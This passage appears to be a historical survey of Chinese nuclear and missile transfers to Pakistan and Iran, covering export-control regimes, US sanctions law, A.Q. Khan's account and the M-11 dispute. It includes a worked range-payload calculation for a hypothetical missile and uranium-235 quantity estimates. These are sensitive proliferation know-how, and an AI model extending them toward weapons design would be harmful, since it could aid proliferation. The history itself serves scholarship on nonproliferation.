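# Chinese nuclear and missile transfers to Pakistan and Iran, and China's entry into export control regimes

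## Export control regimes, US sanctions law and China's arms exports in the 1980s

In the 1980s and 1990s, Chinese state companies supplied nuclear and missile technology to several countries, chiefly Pakistan and Iran. The United States responded with sanctions and offers of trade and technology in return for restraint. China made a series of pledges and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992, the Zangger Committee in 1997 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004. It also applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2004, but the regime's members have never admitted it.

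Whether a given sale broke a rule depends on the rule and the date of the sale. China had accepted almost none of the rules when the sales began.

### The treaty and its safeguards

The NPT came into force in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties join as non-nuclear-weapon states. *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1996 survey by the US Congressional Research Service, quotes the two articles that govern exports. Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Article III, which covers civilian trade, bars all parties from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear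 material, or with equipment specially designed to process or produce it, unless safeguards cover the material.

Safeguards are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows peaceful nuclear projects and does not limit missile exports. China acceded only in March 1992, so its exports in the 1980s could not have breached the treaty, even if they were objectionable on other grounds.

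Safeguards can cover a single facility or all of a country's nuclear facilities. Suppose a state buys a power reactor and lets inspectors into it, but also runs an uninspected enrichment plant. A supplier that requires safeguards only on the reactor has met its obligation, while one that insists on full-scope safeguards must refuse the sale until the buyer opens the enrichment plant too. Because the buyer needs fuel or reactors, the stricter condition gives suppliers leverage over the rest of the buyer's nuclear program, but only as long as they all insist on it.

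The case of South Africa showed how easily one seller could undermine export controls. In 1981 the United States was withholding low-enriched uranium, the fuel for ordinary power reactors, to push South Africa to join the NPT and accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. *Bombs from Beijing* (1991), a report by the Wisconsin Project, an American research group that wanted tougher measures against China, draws on German and American diplomatic papers to describe how South Africa got uranium from China instead. A West German broker, Alfred Hempel, arranged two Chinese shipments of 30 tons each, about two thirds of the first fuel load for South Africa's new reactors. The State Department saw no way to block them.

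### Three groups of suppliers

An export control regime is an informal group of supplier states that agree on common lists and rules for sensitive exports. It is not a treaty and cannot punish anyone.

The Zangger Committee was formed in the early 1970s because Article III of the NPT is vague about equipment. Its members keep a "trigger list" of nuclear items whose export requires safeguards. Supplier states formed the NSG after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. They first met in London, so their rules appear in early documents as the "London guidelines". These rules went further than the NPT. According to the CIA's *China*, a declassified paper from the mid-1980s on Chinese nuclear exports, a buyer also had to promise not to make nuclear explosives of any kind, protect the material physically and accept limits on transferring it to others. In 1992 the members added controls on dual-use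 items, which have both civilian and weapons uses, and made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply.

Missile controls had no treaty to build on. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, five Western governments began talks in 1983, Canada and Japan joined them, and the seven announced the regime on 16 April 1987. It now has 35 members. Its central threshold is a missile able to carry 500 kg for 300 km. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, reports the explanation of Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, that 500 kg is the mass of a fairly crude nuclear weapon and 300 km is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where anyone expected a nuclear war.

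The list is divided into two categories. Category I covers complete missiles above the threshold, their main subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets, and the factories that make them. Category II covers other components, materials and technology, most of which also have civilian uses. Since the early 1990s it has also included missiles that can carry a smaller payload 300 km. The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* set "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports and prohibit the sale of production facilities. Governments should exercise restraint over Category II exports and consider them case by case. If a government judges that the buyer intends to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the presumption of denial extends to everything on the list and to any missile, listed or not. The guidelines also contain a catch-all control, which requires an exporter to get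 a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have warned that it may be used in a missile meant to deliver such weapons.

Compliance with the MTCR is voluntary. Its guidelines leave every export to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* notes that no member can veto another's sale. When considering an applicant, members look for effective, enforced export controls in its national law. Admission requires consensus, however, so a single member can block an applicant indefinitely. Italy alone kept India out in 2015, and India joined a year later only after what NTI describes as a deal with Rome.

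### The 500 kg and 300 km test

A seller can try to slip under the threshold by advertising a missile with a heavy warhead and a range just short of 300 km. Take an invented example, a single-stage missile with these masses:

- propellant: 2,200 kg
- empty missile: 800 kg
- warhead: 800 kg

The brochure gives a range of 290 km. On paper the missile falls short of Category I.

Now fit a 500 kg warhead. A rocket's final speed grows with the logarithm of its launch mass divided by its mass once the propellant is gone. With the heavy warhead that ratio is 3,800 to 1,600, or 2.375, and its natural logarithm is 0.865. With the light one it is 3,500 to 1,300, or 2.69, with a logarithm of 0.990. The missile therefore ends its burn about 14 per cent faster. Over short distances, ignoring air resistance, range grows with the square of speed:

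290 km × (0.990 / 0.865)² ≈ 380 km

With a lighter payload and no other change, the same missile now exceeds the range threshold by 80 km. A real calculation would include drag and the distance covered while the engine burns, which would change the figure, but a lighter payload would still increase the range.

The test is therefore based on what a missile could do, not on what the seller advertises. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) tells governments to take account of the trade-off between range and payload. It defines range as the maximum the design allows with full tanks and the best trajectory. It disregards operational restrictions, so a promise to fly the missile only short distances does not affect the result. Diplomats call this "inherent capability". It matters for China's M-11, the missile at the centre of the dispute over Pakistan, because the M-11's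 advertised range was almost exactly at the threshold.

### What American law adds

The MTCR has no means of enforcement, so Congress added penalties to US law in November 1990. Amendments to the Arms Export Control Act and the Export Administration Act require the president to penalise any foreign person who knowingly trades in MTCR items that help a country outside the regime build missiles. The penalties also apply to attempting such a sale or arranging it for someone else, and their size depends on the category of the goods.

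| | Category II transfer | Category I transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two years | At least two years |
| US export licences denied | Missile equipment and technology | All munitions, and all items under the Export Administration Act |
| US government contracts denied | Missile equipment and technology | All |

A ban on imports from the seller can follow if the president finds that the transfer contributed substantially to the buyer's missiles.

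Under US sanctions law, a company that sells missile parts loses access to American missile technology for two years, while one that sells a whole missile could lose nearly all controlled trade with the United States. This difference gives sellers, and the American companies that do business with them, a strong interest in exactly what was shipped. When Washington sanctioned Chinese companies over the M-11 in 1991 and 1993, it made the finding that carried the lighter penalty both times.

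The law exempts countries that belong to the MTCR, or that control missile exports to its standard under an international understanding with the United States. For all others, the president may waive required sanctions on the ground that doing so is "essential" to national security. George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton each waived missile sanctions on China.

Senator Jesse Helms introduced another provision in 1991 with China in mind. For most non-market economies, it extends a sanction on one company to all the government's missile activities and to its activities affecting electronics, space systems and military aircraft. Without it, Beijing could have moved a contract from one state firm to another.

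Nuclear exports fall under separate laws. Under a 1994 act, the United States must cut off export credit if a "country" has "willfully aided or abetted" another in getting a bomb. Showing from the outside that a government acted willfully is much harder than meeting the missile law's standard, which requires only that the seller knew what it was doing.

### The sellers

Four Chinese companies recur in the cases. China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) took over the nuclear ministry's business in 1988. US officials believed in 1981 that its trading arm, the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, had signed contracts with Hempel. China Precision Machinery Import and Export Corporation (CPMIEC) markets missiles abroad. China Great Wall Industry Corporation has sold satellite launches since 1986. Many of the satellites were American, so the company was unusually vulnerable to US decisions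 on export licences. China North Industries Corporation (NORINCO) makes most kinds of arms. Spector records that the United States sanctioned it in 2003 for sending missile technology to Iran.

All four belong to the state, but ownership does not show who approved a sale. The Congressional Research Service reported in 1996 that the State Council, China's cabinet, directly controlled CPMIEC and Great Wall. A 1995 Chinese white paper described a committee under the State Council and the Central Military Commission that had to examine every major arms contract. Some analysts doubted that this system worked. They thought that officers with family ties to the top leaders ran the trade and did not answer to the Foreign Ministry, which did most of the negotiating with Washington. Others replied that China had no private arms makers, and that a government so able to suppress dissent could surely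 stop a missile shipment when it wanted to.

The two views probably fit different sales. China's foreign minister publicly defended the sale of large missiles to Saudi Arabia. Exports of heavy water, which certain reactors need to run on natural uranium, seem to have received far less thought. After talks in Beijing in 1981, French diplomats reported that each Chinese department was trying "in its own way" to bring in foreign exchange, with no real policy. The US practice of sanctioning an "entity" leaves open whether the state directed the sale, and often Washington did not know.

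### Why China started to sell

During the 1960s and 1970s China did not object to new states acquiring nuclear weapons and denounced the NPT as discrimination against poorer countries, but it stayed out of the commercial trade in arms and nuclear materials. In late 1979 the State Council ordered its ministries to begin selling surpluses, according to a US intelligence estimate of January 1983 quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). American analysts believed that Chinese leaders had realised in 1979 that they lacked the money for an "initially grandiose modernization program". They concluded that China had been exporting nuclear materials without safeguards since 1981, "mainly to earn hard currency".

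China's sales of heavy water to India are hard to explain as strategy. According to the Wisconsin Project, China sold India at least 130 tons through Hempel between 1982 and 1987, even though the two countries had fought a war in 1962 and India was the chief enemy of China's friend Pakistan. India needed about 240 tons to start its Madras reactor and had made no more than 180. Legitimate suppliers would have insisted on inspections, but with 60 tons from China, India could start the reactor without them and keep the plutonium for weapons. German auditors who examined Hempel's books also found that he had paid his Chinese partners a bribe of 6,500 marks in April 1985.

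Ignorance cannot explain much of China's conduct either. In August 1981, a Chinese assistant foreign minister acknowledged that other governments had told him an earlier uranium delivery had ended up in Argentina. The next year, Hempel sent Argentina roughly 50 more tons of Chinese heavy water. In January 1984, Premier Zhao Ziyang declared at a White House dinner that China did not help other countries to develop nuclear weapons, but three more shipments reached India by August. That September, having just joined the IAEA, China said it would ask its customers to accept safeguards, but another 16.7 tons of heavy water went to India without safeguards in 1987.

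Money was not China's only motive for selling arms. The 1983 analysts thought Pakistan might be a special case because its alliance with China dated back to 1963. Political influence was also a motive in 1987, when China secretly sold about 36 intermediate-range missiles to Saudi Arabia, which still recognised Taiwan, for at least $3 billion.

### How outsiders know, and how they can be wrong

Nearly all public information about these transfers originated with the US government. Hempel's account books are an exception, and they are better evidence than most of the evidence below.

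News of such deals usually comes first from leaks to newspapers. In April 1991 leaked CIA reports revealed that China was building a reactor in Algeria. Algeria admitted it and put the reactor's power at 15 megawatts, but some American experts thought it might be 60, judging by the size of the cooling towers. The reactor could make enough plutonium for about two crude bombs every three years at 15 megawatts, or nearly three a year at 60.

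Declassified files come out decades after the events, with parts redacted. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) publishes and annotates the CIA's first releases on Chinese help to Pakistan's bomb. Long passages are blacked out, often the ones that contain the evidence. Even uncensored estimates can be badly wrong. In July 1982 American analysts thought Pakistan could have between ten and twenty weapons by the end of 1986, but Burr notes that it barely had one in 1987.

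IAEA findings carry more weight because inspectors take samples and read records on site. But inspectors see only what they have access to, and Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme through the 1980s while under safeguards. A clean report is therefore much weaker evidence than a finding that something is wrong.

Reports to Congress form the longest series. From 1997, US intelligence agencies had to publish an unclassified account of who was supplying weapons technology to whom. The last report covered 2011, after which Congress dropped the requirement. The wording is so cautious that it is evasive. The Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* recounts that in 2003 the agencies told Congress that contacts between Chinese entities and Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme could not be ruled out, which is consistent with extensive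 contact or none.

In the best-known American mistake, US intelligence received information in July 1993 that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, two ingredients of poison gas, to Iran. John Tkacik, then the State Department's chief China analyst, described the affair in an oral history excerpted in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018). His colleagues thought the information was "solid gold", and it went straight to the president. American diplomats first asked, as if it were a general question, whether exporting such a chemical would break Chinese law. When told that it would, they named the ship, and China denied that the chemicals were aboard.

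American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe* for weeks. According to Tkacik, customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the manifest, but the containers were stacked too close together for anyone to open its doors. In late August China agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi inspectors searched more than 600 containers with American and Chinese officials present, and found that the suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens.

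The State Department admitted that the search had found no trace of the chemicals, but insisted that the original information had come from "a number of credible sources". The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported that some officials privately held that the crew had unloaded or dumped the cargo on the way. No search could have disproved this, but it fits poorly with Tkacik's recollection that American military attachés watched the ship for its entire twelve hours in Jakarta. Tkacik never learned whether the Chinese had planted the story or a container had failed to make it onto the ship.

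China demanded an apology and $13 million for the search of its ship. Washington had imposed its second round of M-11 sanctions only days before the search began, and the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* observed that Chinese officials deliberately described both accusations in the same words, implying that if American intelligence was wrong about the ship, it could also be wrong about the missile parts. This argument was weak because the two cases rested on different evidence, but the public had not seen the evidence in either case, and only the accusation about the ship could be checked by a search.

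## Bomb design and enriched uranium for Pakistan

China's gravest known act of proliferation was a nuclear exchange with Pakistan that began in the mid-1970s. Pakistan gave China centrifuge technology stolen from Europe. In return, China supplied a bomb design and a large amount of uranium, some of it weapons-grade.

Most of the detail comes from one participant, Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. He described the deal in a letter to his wife in December 2003, in an 11-page narrative he wrote after Pakistan detained him in January 2004, and in a five-page summary of the dealings with China. The British journalist Simon Henderson gave copies to the Washington Post, whose reporters Smith and Warrick made the contents public in November 2009 in *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes*. The full article, reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation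 Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009), quotes Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists as saying he knew of no other case in which a nuclear-weapon state had given highly enriched uranium to a non-nuclear country for military use.

### Khan's account of the exchange

China and Pakistan had each fought India, and China had been Pakistan's main arms supplier since 1965, when the United States stopped selling weapons to both Pakistan and India. India's 1974 nuclear test prompted Khan, then working for a Dutch centrifuge company, to offer his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gas, to separate the isotope that bombs need. According to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers. Bhutto gave Khan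 his own laboratory in July 1976.

Khan wrote that Bhutto and Mao Zedong settled the terms in the middle of that year. Mao died in September, and Khan travelled to Beijing for the funeral with two other Pakistani officials. Over several days he explained to three senior men in the Chinese weapons programme how European centrifuge designs could speed up China's lagging enrichment work. His laboratory was then less than two months old, so he could have offered little beyond the blueprints and the list of suppliers.

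The practical work took place at Hanzhong in central China. Khan wrote in *A letter written by A.Q. Khan to his wife*, "We put up a centrifuge plant," and Pakistan sent 135 planeloads of machines, valves and gauges for it. Teams from each country stayed in the other for weeks at a time. Khan's colleagues were struggling to make their own uranium hexafluoride, and China supplied 15 tons of it, 10 tons natural and 5 tons enriched to 3 per cent. Khan said this gas allowed his laboratory to start producing weapons-grade uranium in 1982.

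By then Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, feared that India or Israel would bomb the nuclear sites. In mid-1982 he sent Khan and a general to Beijing to ask to borrow enough weapons-grade uranium for a few bombs. Khan wrote that Deng Xiaoping approved the request and that the Pakistanis flew to Urumqi in western China, where Chinese soldiers packed 50 one-kilogram ingots into five boxes. China also gave them drawings of a simple weapon it had already tested.

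Khan claimed that Pakistan kept the metal in storage until 1985, when he asked whether China wanted it back. After a few days, the Chinese replied that Pakistan should consider it a gift, in gratitude for its help. Khan's laboratory then turned it into two more weapons.

Khan also wrote in the letter that China had helped the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, his domestic rival, with a hexafluoride plant, a plutonium production reactor and a reprocessing plant. He gave no dates or quantities.

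### What the uranium was worth

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for one weapon after losses in manufacture. If the Chinese metal was 90 per cent uranium-235, the sum is:

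50 kg × 0.90 = 45 kg of uranium-235 = 1.8 significant quantities

This agrees with Khan's own statement that the gift was enough for two weapons.

The hexafluoride attracts less attention than the ingots but contained more usable uranium. About two thirds of the gas by weight is uranium, so the 10 tons of natural material held some 48 kg of uranium-235 and the 5 tons at 3 per cent about 101 kg. If Pakistan's centrifuges left 0.3 per cent in the waste, the whole supply would have yielded around 130 kg of weapons-grade uranium, more than twice as much as the ingots provided. The 3 per cent gas also saved time, because more than half of the enrichment work was already done. The ingots gave Pakistan a reserve that would survive the bombing of its enrichment plant.

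### Whether to believe Khan

Khan had strong reasons to slant his account. In *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, Pollack (2012) describes him writing the letter on the day his world collapsed and including instructions for passing his version to sympathetic journalists. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, warned in Arms Control Wonk's *Leaks and Motives of AQ Khan* (2010) that Khan was "a perp, trying to save his own skin". Lewis thought the papers, including the summary on China, served to show that senior Pakistani officials had approved everything Khan did and that he had done it for his country.

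Khan's account of the dealings with Iran looks false on at least one point. Albright and Brannan pointed out in *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan* that he dated the first centrifuge help to 1989 or later and blamed others for it, whereas the IAEA had traced it to 1987 and to his own network. They also questioned the objectivity of Henderson, who had wanted Khan's cooperation on a biography. When the Post published the Iran story in 2010, Khan called it a "pack of lies", although it rested largely on a statement that the newspaper had verified as his.

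He reacted differently to the story about China. Gulf News' *Khan affirms story on nuclear dealings* reports that he confirmed it to a Pakistani newspaper, and that government prosecutors then accused him in court of leaking national secrets and asked the judges to stop him from talking to foreign journalists. Pakistan's foreign ministry had just called the same article "baseless". The accusation seems inconsistent with that denial, since an invented story would not reveal secrets, though the prosecutors may have had other disclosures in mind.

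The letter's purpose also supports its credibility. Khan wrote it as a threat, claiming to have proof "stashed somewhere safely" for the press, and such threats work best when the recipients know the story is true. He was also vain and boasted that a country unable to make bicycle chains had mastered the most advanced nuclear technology. Admitting that China had given him uranium and drawings did not help that reputation.

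The parts of Khan's account that flatter him deserve less trust. Khan said that Pakistan had made a few bombs from its own uranium by 1985 and so did not need China's, but Burr judges that Pakistan barely had one weapon in 1987. Pakistan may have depended on the Chinese uranium much more than Khan admitted.

### The evidence for each transfer

American assessments written two decades before Khan's letter are a useful check on it. In a July 1977 memo published by the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that obtains and releases declassified US documents, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance reported that China was beginning to offer fuel services and technical help for a Pakistani power reactor. In September 1979 a senior arms control official, Charles Van Doren, told a presidential advisory committee that he did not think China was doing anything to help Pakistan get the bomb. According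 to Khan's dates, the exchange had by then been going on for three years. In a review that December, the CIA found signs of cooperation but called its nature and extent uncertain.

A January 1983 estimate by the intelligence agencies, which Burr published, reports that China gave "verbal consent" in 1974 to help Pakistan develop a nuclear explosive, and a "hedged and conditional commitment" in 1976 to provide weapons technology. The 1976 date supports the one Khan gave. If China did consent in 1974, it agreed in principle before Khan came home from the Netherlands, and he played a smaller part in starting the relationship than he claimed.

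The evidence that Pakistan helped China with centrifuges is weaker. Burr thinks the estimate's reference to Chinese "involvement" in Pakistani enrichment probably means technology that Pakistan shared with China. The Post's reporters said they had corroborated much of Khan's material through interviews in Pakistan and elsewhere, but they did not specify which parts. Nobody else has publicly confirmed the 135 flights.

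There is better evidence that China helped Pakistan enrich uranium. A State Department paper of June 1983 stated that the two countries had cooperated in producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb. The Wisconsin Project reported in 1991 that observers had seen Chinese scientists in 1984 at Kahuta, the secret site of Pakistan's centrifuges. Both statements are consistent with China delivering gas or giving advice on centrifuges, and neither mentions weapons-grade uranium.

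Two pieces of evidence besides Khan's account support the claim that China gave Pakistan this uranium. Fred McGoldrick, who worked on nonproliferation at the State Department under Reagan and Clinton, recalled in the article reprinted by the USAF Counterproliferation Center that the United States had learned of both the design and the uranium transfers during the 1980s. Unnamed officials added that many particles found on nuclear-related materials from Pakistan carried "signatures" characteristic of the Chinese bomb programme. Physical traces are hard to fake, but particles alone cannot establish when the material arrived or how much there was. China very likely supplied weapons-grade uranium, but the 50 kg figure comes only from Khan.

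The design transfer is the best documented of all, although American officials were still unsure of it in 1983. In the January estimate they raised the possibility that China had handed over "a fairly comprehensive package of proven nuclear weapon design information", and in the June paper they put "possibly" before the reference to the design. Twenty years later Libya gave up its weapons programme and turned over papers that Khan's smuggling network had apparently sold it. Warrick and Slevin (2004), in *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China*, reported that the papers arrived in two plastic bags from an Islamabad tailor's shop and contained instructions for building a bomb that resembled one China had tested in the 1960s.

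The main documents found in Libya were in English and only a few secondary ones had Chinese text, although some later retellings give the impression that Libya had a Chinese blueprint. Many were "copies of copies of copies", and a European investigator said that the middleman who delivered them had covered his tracks. The identification therefore depends mainly on weapon experts, who recognized the device, and on notes which suggested to officials that Chinese specialists had coached the Pakistanis for several years. This evidence did not come from Khan, and it is strong evidence that the design came from China. Lincy (2021), in *Hearing on "China's Nuclear Forces"*, told a US congressional commission that China had shared the "complete design" of a tested weapon. That may well be true of what Pakistan received, but the Libyan set lacked a few key parts and so does not confirm it.

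Reed (2008) claims in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* that China tested a bomb for Pakistan, writing that the two countries' cooperation led to a joint test in China soon after an American visitor left in the spring of 1990. Reed and his co-author Danny Stillman later dated the test to 26 May 1990, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*. Both men had relevant experience. Physics Today's *Why China helped countries like Pakistan, North Korea build nuclear bombs* (2009) notes that Reed had designed two nuclear weapons and served as secretary of the US Air Force, and that Stillman had run technical intelligence at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

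The visitor was Stillman, who learned during a tour of a Shanghai institute of the "extensive hospitality" that China had extended to Pakistani nuclear scientists in the late 1980s. That hospitality does not show that China tested a bomb for Pakistan. *Pakistan-China* (1985), a Defense Intelligence Agency cable from that December, has "Nuclear Weapons Production and Testing" in its full title, but its published summary mentions only possible Chinese assistance and reports that Pakistan had acquired a weapon that October. Khan's letter lists what China did for Pakistan and does not include a test. Even an explosion at the Chinese test site on the right day would not show whose bomb it was. Without a document or a witness, the claim remains an allegation by two well-placed authors.

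### Denials and the law

China's answers about whether it had helped Pakistan develop nuclear weapons changed over the years. In December 1982 the American ambassador in Beijing, Arthur Hummel, reported that Chinese officials said they had not helped any country to develop nuclear weapons, yet refused to give an "unequivocal answer" about Pakistan. In May 1989 a Chinese diplomat flatly denied that China had helped Pakistan with weapons. He added that since joining the IAEA in 1984 China had required safeguards from every country it cooperated with, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the heavy water that went to India without safeguards in 1987. When the Post asked in 2009 about Khan's claims about 1982, the foreign ministry did not address them. It replied that China, as a member of the NPT since 1992, strictly observed its duty to prevent proliferation.

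Pakistan issued a broader denial with less explanation. Its foreign office spokesman, Abdul Basit, said that the article was timed to malign both countries and that their cooperation had "always been above board".

Khan did not deny the transfers but argued, correctly, that they were legal because neither country had signed the NPT. Had the treaty bound China in 1982, giving Pakistan bomb drawings and weapons uranium would have clearly breached Article I, but China did not accede until a decade later, and Pakistan never has. There is also less uncertainty about who approved this transfer than there is for many other Chinese exports. If Khan's account is right, China's leader personally approved the uranium and its army packed it.

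US law gave Washington some leverage because China wanted American reactors, and Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act barred nuclear exports to any country that helped a non-nuclear state acquire the bomb. The Reagan administration therefore needed an assurance from China before signing a nuclear cooperation agreement, and Premier Zhao Ziyang gave one in his White House toast of January 1984. Paul Wolfowitz, then the State Department's senior official for East Asia, wrote in an internal memo that the statement was designed to resolve the concern about "past Chinese assistance to Pakistan".

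Zhao had spoken only in the present tense, so his promise did not explicitly cover future help. The embassy in Beijing reported that China "will" not help other countries get the bomb, but a reader in Washington noted in the margin that the premier had not mentioned the future. Chinese officials agreed in private that the promise covered future help, but the administration never got that in writing. The sightings of Chinese scientists at Kahuta came soon after the two sides initialled the agreement in April.

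### Why Washington kept quiet

McGoldrick said of the American response, "We did confront them, and they denied it." The United States never raised the uranium in public and imposed no sanctions on China for it. Congress came closest to penalizing China when it made reactor sales under the 1985 nuclear agreement conditional on a presidential certification, which no president gave until 1997.

Afghanistan is part of the explanation. In spring 1979 Jimmy Carter cut off aid to Pakistan under the Symington amendment, a law against unsafeguarded nuclear activities. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. The United States could arm the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, and Carter's administration agreed to waive the penalties as long as Pakistan did not test a bomb. China had already been pressing for this. Van Doren told his committee in 1979 that Beijing wanted Washington to support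 Pakistan against the Soviet Union, and saw punishing Pakistan as "cutting off your nose to spite your face". Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* reports, citing US documents, that Deng had a key role in winning American support for Pakistan despite its nuclear programme. According to Khan, Deng later approved the uranium transfer.

In 1982 the Reagan administration sent Vernon Walters, a retired general, to confront Zia about Pakistan's nuclear program. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Walters told Zia that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" of Pakistani agents ordering weapon components abroad. Zia denied it, and Walters concluded that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met.

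Reagan met Zia at the White House on 7 December 1982, the same year the ingots left Urumqi. According to the National Security Archive, he set four limits for Pakistan: it must not assemble or test a bomb, transfer the technology to others, violate international safeguards, or reprocess fuel outside them. These limits did not prohibit Pakistan from enriching uranium at Kahuta or accepting enriched uranium from China. The administration also backed the sale of F-16 fighters with advanced radar, although the CIA warned that Pakistan would share the technology with China.

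Washington also had strategic and commercial reasons to seek closer ties with China. A directive Reagan issued in April 1984, quoted by the Nautilus Institute, aimed to "promote a China that remains independent of the Soviet orbit" and to expand cooperation against the Soviet threat. The first significant contract for American military equipment followed in July. The embassy saw billions of dollars in possible reactor contracts for companies such as Westinghouse, and argued that nuclear trade would give the United States a channel for influencing Chinese exports.

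These interests affected how officials handled the intelligence. A memo in the CIA's *21 December SIG on Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation with China* (1983) describes a December 1982 interagency meeting at which opponents of nuclear cooperation wanted to strengthen the paragraph on intelligence and supporters wanted to weaken it. The CIA's representatives insisted on quoting published intelligence word for word and declined to discuss the evidence behind it.

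McGoldrick defended the silence as ordinary diplomacy, arguing that a government does not embarrass another in public if it wants it to change its behaviour. China began to talk about safeguards, but it kept helping Pakistan after the private complaints, and Khan's network passed the bomb design on to Libya. Jonathan Wolfsthal, a nonproliferation expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told Warrick and Slevin that the United States had made a mistake by looking the other way.

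The United States stopped most aid to Pakistan after the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, which shows how much the Afghan war had mattered to American policy. A 1985 law required the president to certify that Pakistan had no bomb for aid to continue, and in 1990 George H. W. Bush declined to do so. China still faced no sanction for having helped Pakistan build the weapon.

China joined the NPT in March 1992. That December, in a paper for the incoming secretary of state, the State Department complained of China's "continuing activities with Pakistan's nuclear weapons program". The declassified version does not describe these activities. Any such help after China joined would have violated the treaty, so Khan's defence of the earlier transfers no longer applied when a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for its centrifuges in the mid-1990s.

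## M-11 missiles for Pakistan and the sanctions of 1991 to 2001

The United States never penalised China for giving Pakistan a bomb design and uranium, but between 1991 and 2001 it sanctioned Chinese companies three times for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. It lifted the first two rounds early in return for Chinese promises about future exports. In 2000 it waived another set of penalties before they took effect, in return for a broader promise, but reports of new Chinese supplies followed each of these deals.

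The dispute began over the M-11, a solid-fuel ballistic missile launched from a truck. China revealed it in 1988 and, according to the Congressional Research Service, reportedly flew it successfully in 1990. The press put its range at about 290 km, just under the MTCR's 300 km threshold. Washington treated it as a Category I missile anyway, because it could carry 500 kg for 300 km. By 1996 most American intelligence agencies reportedly thought that Pakistan had probably made nuclear warheads small enough for it.

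### The first sanctions and the first pledge

Pakistan ordered M-11s, launchers and supporting equipment from CPMIEC, China's missile export company, under a 1988 contract. The contract is known from a leak to the Washington Times, which reported in September 1994 that Pakistan had paid $83 million in late 1992 and had just agreed to pay another $15 million. The sale had already become news in April 1991, after American intelligence saw M-11 launcher trucks in Pakistan. China may also have sent dummy missiles for practice.

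On 30 April 1991 the White House refused to license American parts for a Chinese satellite, citing "proliferation concerns" about Chinese companies. Four weeks later George H. W. Bush renewed China's normal trading rights and, on the same day, announced missile sanctions. The sanctions took effect in June against CPMIEC and China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which sold satellite launches. They stopped exports of missile technology, of fast computers that could help with flight tests, and of American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. The MTCR lists launcher trucks in Category II, so the sighting of them in Pakistan supported only the lighter of the two penalties in American law.

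That November, Secretary of State James Baker became the most senior American official to visit Beijing publicly since the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. On 17 November he told reporters that the Chinese intended to observe the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters", and that the Americans understood this to cover the M-11 and the longer-range M-9. No Chinese official appeared with him. A foreign ministry spokesman said only that China "may consider observing" the guidelines. Washington asked for a clearer statement, and four days later the ministry said that China "intends to abide" by them.

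Bush met Premier Li Peng at the United Nations on 31 January 1992 without getting a written assurance. Foreign Minister Qian Qichen sent one the next day, in a letter that was still secret in 1996. The foreign ministry made its strongest public statement on 22 February, saying that once the United States had effectively lifted the sanctions, China would follow the guidelines of the "existing" regime in exporting missiles and missile technology. The statement did not mention the M-11. Bush waived the sanctions on 23 March, nine months after they began.

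On the day Bush met Li, the New York Times reported intelligence that China had delivered guidance units for M-11s to Pakistan. Some senators heard in a briefing that China also had contracts to sell missile and nuclear-related technology to Pakistan, Syria and Iran.

### Thirty-four missiles

Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, gave the most specific public account of the delivery. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June 1998 that China had delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992, according to *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* by the congressional analyst Shirley Kan (2002). That was eight months after the waiver and two months after Bush had announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. The reported payment of $83 million in late 1992 fits that date.

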